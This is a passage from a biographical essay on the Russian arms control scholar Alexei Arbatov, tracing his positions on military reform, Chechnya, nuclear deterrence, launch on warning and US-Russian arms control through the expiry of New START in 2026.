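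Conscription made most sense if Russia might have to fight a large war, because it gives a country a reserve of trained men. The generals thought such a war possible. On 2 October 2003 the Defence Ministry presented a 70-page document on military policy to Putin, senior officers and invited guests. Arms Control Today reported that Colonel General Yuri Baluyevsky, deputy chief of the General Staff, spoke at the meeting about an "anti-Russian orientation" in NATO and possible plans to lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons. NATO was also about to admit the Baltic states, on Russia's border, and Moscow worried that the alliance might station nuclear weapons there.

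Arbatov replied the next day that the General Staff was preparing for yesterday's war. In Yabloko's press release he welcomed the political part of the document and Ivanov's conclusion that no state or alliance threatened Russia at present. The military part contradicted both. It named no enemy but described large wars against an opponent with precision weapons, which could only mean the United States and NATO. In *One War Is Not Enough*, he told Nikolsky (2003) that Russia would have to double or triple its forces for such a war, while the document kept them at a million.

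Ivan Safranchuk, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, read the document differently, pointing out that, unlike the 2000 doctrine, it did not describe NATO's expansion as a major threat. Baluyevsky's remarks support Arbatov's reading. But in 2000 Arbatov had recommended stronger defences against a NATO air campaign, so he can hardly have thought all such preparation obsolete. His better argument was that an army of a million, mostly conscripts, was suited neither to that task nor to a war against guerrillas.

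He and Safranchuk welcomed the document's publication because it allowed a public debate, but they regretted Ivanov's announcement that military reform was over. Reform in fact continued. Russia cut conscript service from two years to one in 2008 and later hired many more volunteers, but it never abolished the draft.

### The second Chechen war

Arbatov opposed the way Russia fought in Chechnya but not the use of force there. Early in 2000 he proposed blockading the capital Grozny, the mountains and the republic's borders, and limiting attacks to guerrilla units and their leaders. Under his plan, Moscow would then offer tough terms to Aslan Maskhadov, the Chechen president. Federal troops had already taken Grozny by the time the Atlantic Council published the proposal in March.

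In the Marshall Center paper he also objected that the law on terrorism allowed the army to act against specific terrorists but not to wage a long campaign with aircraft and artillery, and that the government had never declared a state of emergency. He put federal losses at 8,000 killed and wounded in eight months and predicted that the guerrilla war would continue.

He also made a working trip to Chechnya to see the war for himself. On 31 May 2001, as he was returning with Evgeny Zelyenov, another member of the Defence Committee, gunmen fired on their border guard helicopter near the village of Nesterovskaya in neighbouring Ingushetia. The pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Leonid Konstantinov, died of his wounds. Afanasyeva's *Lieutenant-Colonel Konstantinov's Law* (2001) reported four days later that fragments had hit both deputies and that surgeons in Moscow operated on them the same evening.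 Interfax's *Militant suspected in attack on helicopter with MPs arrested (Part 2)* reported that prosecutors gave the same account when they announced the arrest of a suspect.

By July 2002 Arbatov (2002) was calling the war a cul-de-sac, in which neither side could defeat the other. In October Chechen gunmen took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre, and about 130 of the hostages died. Arbatov then gave Falaleev (2002), in *What Should We Do About Chechnya?*, a more detailed plan:

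- close Chechnya's borders to fighters and weapons, at a cost of tens of billions of roubles;
- put one presidential envoy in charge of both troops and civilian officials;
- replace conscripts with contract soldiers, and stop shelling villages and carrying out mass searches;
- after a year or less, negotiate with people who controlled most of the guerrillas and had no part in terrorism.

He rejected plans to hand policing to local Chechens, who he said often worked with the guerrillas.

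That November he also criticised the government for hiding the cost of the war. He told Novaya Gazeta that the spending was typical of a war and not of an "operation", the official term, and questioned why the budget did not list it separately. Arkady Baskaev, a deputy who had once commanded the Grozny garrison, estimated in January 2003 that the war took at least 30 percent of the Defence Ministry's budget, according to North Caucasus Weekly's *War Proving Costly*. Arbatov's estimate in 2000 had come to about a third.

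In March 2003 the Kremlin held a referendum in Chechnya on a constitution that kept the republic in Russia. According to RIA Novosti (2003), Putin said the result had solved the country's last serious problem of territorial integrity. In *Election at war time is nonsense*, Arbatov told Gorodetskaya (2003) that Chechens had voted for peace and that most had not read the text. The vote did not settle whether soldiers could arrest people without a prosecutor's warrant or demand bribes at checkpoints. He compared it to asking people who travel on foot whether they would prefer a Mercedes or a Jaguar. However, he did not want the army to leave, because he expected everyone who had worked with it to be slaughtered.

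Arbatov predicted that the Kremlin would make Akhmad Kadyrov, its chosen administrator, president of Chechnya, and that Kadyrov would have little authority. Kadyrov became president in October 2003 and was killed by a bomb seven months later. His son Ramzan later ruled Chechnya with local forces of the kind Arbatov had distrusted. Moscow ended its counter-terrorist operation in 2009 without the negotiations Arbatov considered essential. He underestimated how far a Chechen strongman with Moscow's money and support could suppress the rebellion, though Ramzan did so with great brutality.

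### Defeat in December 2003

A few days before the parliamentary election of December 2003, Arbatov told the news agency AFP that he had little doubt Putin's aides were orchestrating the result. Yabloko won less than the 5 percent of the vote a party needed to get seats from its national list. Arbatov had always entered the Duma on that list, so he lost his seat.

In Washington the following March, soon after joining the Carnegie Moscow Center, he gave his explanation for the failure of army reform. According to the center's *Russia's Defense Policy* (2004), he said the budget had grown by 600 billion roubles, more than enough to pay for reform. But Putin had strengthened the bureaucracy at the expense of parliament, the courts and society, and Arbatov believed real reform needed open debate. This cannot be the whole explanation, since reform had also failed in the 1990s, when the Duma and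 the press were freer and the state had much less money.

Arbatov stayed active in Yabloko after the defeat. In 2004 he was a deputy chairman of the party and sat on its Federal Council and the council's bureau.

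## IMEMO, Carnegie and the case for arms control since 2004

Arbatov kept his research post while he sat in the Duma. PIR Center says that he has headed the Center for International Security at IMEMO since 1994, although another biography gives 2002. In March 2004 he also took over the nonproliferation programme of the Carnegie Moscow Center, the Russian branch of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The Endowment announced in a press release, *Former Duma Deputy Alexei Arbatov Joins Carnegie Moscow Center* (2004), that the programme would study how the "legitimate" nuclear states work against nonproliferation, intentionally or not. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers and obliges to negotiate on disarmament. Arbatov left the centre in 2017 but went on writing for it. The Russian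 government closed it in April 2022.

The Russian Academy of Sciences made him a corresponding member in 2003 and a full member in 2011. He served on the commission on weapons of mass destruction led by Hans Blix, the former UN weapons inspector, and on a later one led by two former foreign ministers, Gareth Evans of Australia and Yoriko Kawaguchi of Japan. In 2009 the second commission proposed reducing the world's nuclear weapons to 2,000 by 2025, but about 12,000 remained that year. The Carnegie Endowment's *Alexey Arbatov* also lists him on the governing board of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the research council of the Russian Foreign Ministry. PIR Center lists his trips as a deputy to Chechnya, Tajikistan, Kosovo and other conflict zones, and then mentions combat awards.

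Arbatov did much of his work in these years with Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general at IMEMO. In *Beyond Nuclear Deterrence* (2006) they argued that Russia and the United States still targeted each other out of habit, and that this hindered cooperation against terrorism and proliferation. They wanted the two countries to move away from mutual deterrence in stages, partly by sharing early warning and missile defence. *A Polycentric Nuclear World* (2017), which they edited, includes a chapter by Dvorkin on models of a nuclear exchange. He found that neither side could destroy more than half of the other's forces, and that an attacker would use 20 percent more weapons than it destroyed. If each side had 1,500 weapons, for example, the attacker would fire 900 to destroy 750, leaving it with 600 and the other side with 750.

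### Why deterrence is not enough

Arbatov used Dvorkin's result in *Nuclear Deterrence* (2019), where he set out the central claim of his later work, that deterrence can keep the peace only alongside treaties that limit and reduce nuclear weapons. Without such treaties, he wrote, it "goes berserk", feeds an arms race and turns any serious crisis into a risk of nuclear war.

Arbatov began by asking why nuclear war seemed more likely to him than in the late 1980s, even though the strategic balance had become much more stable by the measures agreed in 1990. The permitted number of strategic warheads had fallen about sixfold and their total explosive power about thirtyfold. There were two warheads per missile or bomber instead of five, and the share of weapons on submarines and mobile launchers had risen from 30 to 40 percent to 60 to 70 percent.

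Arbatov argued that engineers and officers design weapons and plans to destroy particular targets, not to deter, because deterrence is too vague an idea to guide an engineer. Each side also plans to win if deterrence fails. In a crisis, political leaders become hostages to those plans. He believed that only negotiated limits could remove the most dangerous plans and weapons, because a government planning alone has no reason to give them up.

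His main example was launch on warning, which Putin said in October 2018 was the basis of Russia's nuclear concept. Arbatov traced this to Russia's reliance on silos, above all for the heavy SS-18 and its successor, the Sarmat, which are too large for mobile launchers. Russia also had submarines and mobile missiles, but its planners apparently did not think these would do enough damage in retaliation.

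Arbatov set out how long Russia's president would have to respond to an American missile attack in *Nuclear Doctrine and Strategic Stability*, an essay written for the Russian International Affairs Council, a state-backed think tank, after Donald Trump's election in November 2024. Russian satellites detect a missile launch within a minute and a half, and radars confirm it after 10 to 15 minutes. An American land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, but a submarine-launched missile takes about 20, which would leave the president five to ten minutes to decide and get the order to the silos.

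In 2019 Arbatov wanted Russia and the United States to abandon launch on warning once they had limited the weapons that threaten silos and command posts. Some Russian officers disagreed. Colonel General Viktor Esin said that if the Americans put medium-range missiles in Europe, Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strike, because the missiles could arrive too quickly for launch on warning. Arbatov replied that American retaliation would be fatal for Russia in either case. Dvorkin's figures support him, since a country that would keep half its forces after an attack does not have to launch before it is hit.

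The reduction in warheads is good evidence that arms control and security can go together. Arbatov has also called it sevenfold, and both figures are reasonable. Under START I's counting rules, each country had slightly more than 10,000 warheads in 1990, and New START, the 2010 treaty, allowed 1,550. The treaties did not cause all of the reduction, since Russia was short of money and George W. Bush chose to make some cuts regardless. The treaties are more clearly responsible for what each side learned about the other. Under New START, by Arbatov's count, the two countries carried out more than 330 on-site inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

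### False alarms, cyberattack and artificial intelligence

In 2017 Arbatov, Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov wrote a chapter on Russian views for *Entanglement*, a Carnegie volume. The book argued that non-nuclear weapons had become so mixed up with nuclear forces and their command systems that the risk of accidental nuclear war was rising.

Arbatov explained in 2019 that conventional cruise missiles might not be able to destroy a silo, but they could hit warning radars, submarines in port, bombers on airfields and the light shelters of mobile missiles. Many of these cruise missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the defender cannot tell which until it explodes. A strike on a Russian radar during a regional war could therefore look like the start of a nuclear attack. In 2000 he had imagined NATO deliberately destroying Russia's deterrent in this way, but by 2019 he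 was more worried that it would happen by mistake.

He also warned that space weapons and cyberattacks could disable early warning systems or set off false alarms. Hypersonic weapons would make it hard for radars to work out in time where a missile was heading. Leaders would then have to order a launch on satellite evidence alone, despite the risk of a false alarm.

He was less certain about how to deal with cyberattacks. In *A New Era of Arms Control* (2019) he admitted that he saw no way to verify a ban. He thought cyberattacks on command systems might do more harm to a first strike, which needs precise coordination, than to retaliation. He hoped at most for a mutual promise not to attack each other's strategic command systems. Neither side could verify it, but the same was true of their earlier promise not to aim missiles at each other.

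Arbatov has written little about artificial intelligence. In the same article he noted that unmanned aircraft and vessels might use it, and proposed that treaties treat them like other weapons, according to vehicle type and maximum tested range. He did not think unmanned aircraft mattered much yet at the strategic level. In the RIAC essay he wrote that the Republicans intended to put the speed and autonomy of command systems ahead of human control over the use of weapons.

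He also edited the IMEMO and MGIMO annual *Strategic Review 2025* (2026), by Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues. Its unsigned introduction describes AI as beyond the reach of traditional arms control and recommends talks on limits on its use in nuclear command systems. His colleagues Natalia Romashkina and Dmitry Stefanovich wrote the chapter on the subject.

### Two countries first, or five

In much of the 2019 article, Arbatov attacked people he called "revisionists", who wanted to replace US-Russian treaties with broad discussions among all the nuclear powers. He considered them more harmful than those who openly believed a nuclear war could be won, because the revisionists gave governments a respectable excuse for dropping existing treaties.

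He argued that states limit their nuclear weapons only when they deter each other, have roughly equal forces and comparable types of weapon, and can check compliance. Russia and the United States meet these conditions, but most other pairs of nuclear states do not. India, for instance, worries about China and Pakistan and has no reason to bargain over French missiles. In 2019 Russia and the United States owned 92 percent of the world's 14,500 nuclear weapons, down from 98 percent of a much larger total in the early 1990s.

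China was the hardest case. If it joined the successor to New START, it could ask for equality with the United States and Russia. Either those two would have to cut their forces to a seventh or an eighth of the existing ceilings, or China could build up sevenfold or eightfold. Arbatov doubted that Washington would like either outcome. He sketched a compromise in which all three would share one ceiling for strategic and medium-range weapons, with a lower cap of 500 to 600 on strategic missiles and bombers to slow a Chinese build-up.

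Arbatov warned that China's plans were uncertain, and its arsenal has since roughly doubled, to about 600 warheads by SIPRI's estimate for 2025. This growth gives Washington a better reason to want China in arms control talks, but it does not make a three-way treaty easier to write, since China still has far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia.

### Against compartmentalisation

Arbatov's argument for talks with Washington depends on compartmentalisation, or keeping arms control separate from other conflicts between the same states. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. In *US-Russian Relations Can Still Get Worse* (2023), Notte, a German specialist on Russian policy, treated the suspension as the end of compartmentalisation. In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, offered to discuss nuclear arms without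 preconditions and cited the Cold War as a precedent.

In PIR Center's *Against Compartmentalization* (2023), Evgeny Buzhinskiy, Sergei Semenov and the center's founder, Vladimir Orlov, rejected the offer. They saw arms control as a means to security, and thought the main threat to Russia was a hotbed of tension on its borders that could grow into a major war, rather than the number of American warheads.

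They argued that Moscow had already tried negotiating security issues separately, yet NATO had moved up to Russia's borders and the treaties on missile defence, medium-range missiles and conventional forces had collapsed. Another round, they said, would produce slow talks with a government that did not keep its agreements. They wanted a single negotiation that covered both nuclear weapons and NATO's activities near Russia, and counted British and French warheads along with American ones.

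They also thought Russia could afford to wait. The superpowers had no rules in 1962, but now New START still guided both sides' planning, even though Russia had suspended it. Neither side was deploying ground-based medium-range missiles, and the centres that exchange warnings about nuclear activity were still working. They expected no arms race in the next few years because the United States lacked the means for a rapid build-up.

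Arbatov disagreed with them about whether limits on nuclear weapons are worth having while the dispute that might cause a war remains unsettled. He thought such a dispute made the limits more necessary. His best historical example is the Moscow summit of May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the first agreement limiting strategic missiles. The Vietnam War was at its height, and two weeks earlier Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet ships used.

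The 1972 example shows that arms control can be kept separate from other conflicts, but not that it usually is. An article in Arms Control Today argues that such compartmentalisation worked only in a very narrow sense, and that the Cold War does not support the idea that disarmament talks can survive outright hostility. Jimmy Carter shelved a signed treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles. In 1972 both leaders wanted an agreement for reasons of their own. Vietnam was also far from the United States, whereas Russian leaders regard Ukraine as vital to their security.

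By 2024 Arbatov had moved some way towards his opponents on timing. He warned that without a US-Russian dialogue the world could slide into "nuclear chaos" (Antonov, Reuters), but he wanted to preserve New START and leave the dialogue until after the war in Ukraine. Russia and the United States should then agree a new treaty, he argued, and China, Britain and France could join the talks later. He was speaking at the tenth Primakov Readings, a Moscow conference (TASS, *Senior Russian diplomat calls for preventing 'nuclear chaos'*), on 25 June 2024 (Reuters, 2024). Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov took up the phrase "nuclear chaos" there, and also said that Russia could ensure its security in an age of AI.

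Arbatov still disagreed with the PIR Center authors about the danger of waiting. In the RIAC essay he cited an estimate that the United States could raise its strategic force from roughly 1,700 warheads to about 3,400 by taking warheads out of storage. This would take less than a year and cost about $100 million. The figures are plausible, since two more warheads on each of 200 land-based missiles and three or four more on each of 240 submarine missiles would add 1,100 to 1,400, and fully loaded bombers could supply the rest. He also mentioned a much higher estimate of 7,130. He expected Russia to be able to add considerably fewer.

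Anton Surikov and other critics of START II had described this danger in the 1990s. New START did not remove it, because the treaty limited deployed warheads but not those in storage. It did forbid both sides from deploying stored warheads beyond the treaty's ceiling, which was a good reason to keep it. On new weapons, Arbatov was closer to the PIR Center authors, since he thought the larger American programmes would take decades and give Russia time to respond.

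Two of the three safeguards the authors relied on did not last. Russia ended its moratorium on medium-range missiles in August 2025, citing American preparations to deploy such missiles in Germany and the Philippines, and New START expired six months later.

### The case for nuclear threats

Other Russians thought the country should make more use of its nuclear weapons. The best known is Sergei Karaganov, a political scientist and honorary chairman of the presidium of the Council on Foreign and Defense Policy, to which Arbatov has also belonged. In *Taking A New Look At Nuclear Peace*, Karaganov (2023) argued that the world would need nuclear deterrence through a long, unstable period, until a new international order and new forms of arms control emerged.

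In another article that June he went much further. He wrote that the West had lost its fear of nuclear war, and that this made a world war more likely. He argued that Russia should restore the fear by lowering its threshold for nuclear use and, if the West still did not retreat over Ukraine, by striking targets in several European countries. He did not believe that an American president would sacrifice Boston for Poznań.

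In the RIAC essay, Arbatov summarised this school's proposals, which ranged from a single strike on Ukraine to group strikes on Britain, France and Germany. He did not name Karaganov. He doubted that Russia could keep such a war limited. American officials had threatened a massive conventional attack on Russian forces if Russia used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and something worse if it struck a NATO country. Karaganov's plan depends on the Americans backing down, and there is no safe way to test whether they would.

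The nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024 allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that poses a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. Under the previous version, the attack had to put the existence of the state in jeopardy. Arbatov conceded that the change might lower the threshold for nuclear use somewhat. He still called the revisions a clarification, because they all concerned retaliation for an attack and did not endorse a first strike or a limited nuclear war.

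He urged Russia to reject both of those ideas, along with controlled escalation and the combined use of nuclear and conventional weapons. He did not list launch on warning, which in 2019 he had wanted to abolish. The essay is also less critical of Moscow than his earlier work. It presents Russia's steps away from arms control as responses to American steps and uses the official term "special military operation" for the war. Russian law has punished public criticism of the army since March 2022.

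### After New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. *End of New START*, from the VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, reports that Trump called the idea "good" and cites the informal observance of an unratified treaty in the 1980s as a precedent. The introduction to *Strategic Review 2025*, which went to press in January 2026, warned that the loss of New START and of the ban on nuclear tests would soon bring down the Non-Proliferation Treaty as well.

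The United States never answered the offer, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Stefanovich, Arbatov's colleague at IMEMO, told Subbotin (2026) in *The World Will Not Collapse on February 5* that "catastrophe" was probably too strong a word. Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov was more alarmed that October, when he called the lack of any legal basis for nuclear arms control "extremely dangerous" (Vesti, 2026).

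In May PIR Center and MGIMO held a round table on the crisis of strategic stability. PIR Center's *Key takeaways of the Speakers at the Round Table* does not list Arbatov among the speakers, but two researchers from his centre at IMEMO disagreed at the event about arms control, his life's work. Dmitry Trenin wanted Russia to "raise the level of intimidation" and to allow for escalation as a way of ending a conflict, which he said might be the last argument capable of preventing a nuclear war. Konstantin Bogdanov preferred a core of binding bilateral agreements, between Russia and the United States and between Russia and China, with talks on nuclear weapons in Europe later.

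The government remained closer to the PIR Center authors' position. In June Ryabkov told Rossiiskaya Gazeta (2026) that Washington was signalling interest in strategic stability talks, but that a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia.

Putin, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November. Blinova (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, reported that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. In their declaration they promised a dialogue on the subject. On 20 November Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. Kommersant (2026) reported that he told the news agency TASS it would be rash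 to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of arms were appearing.
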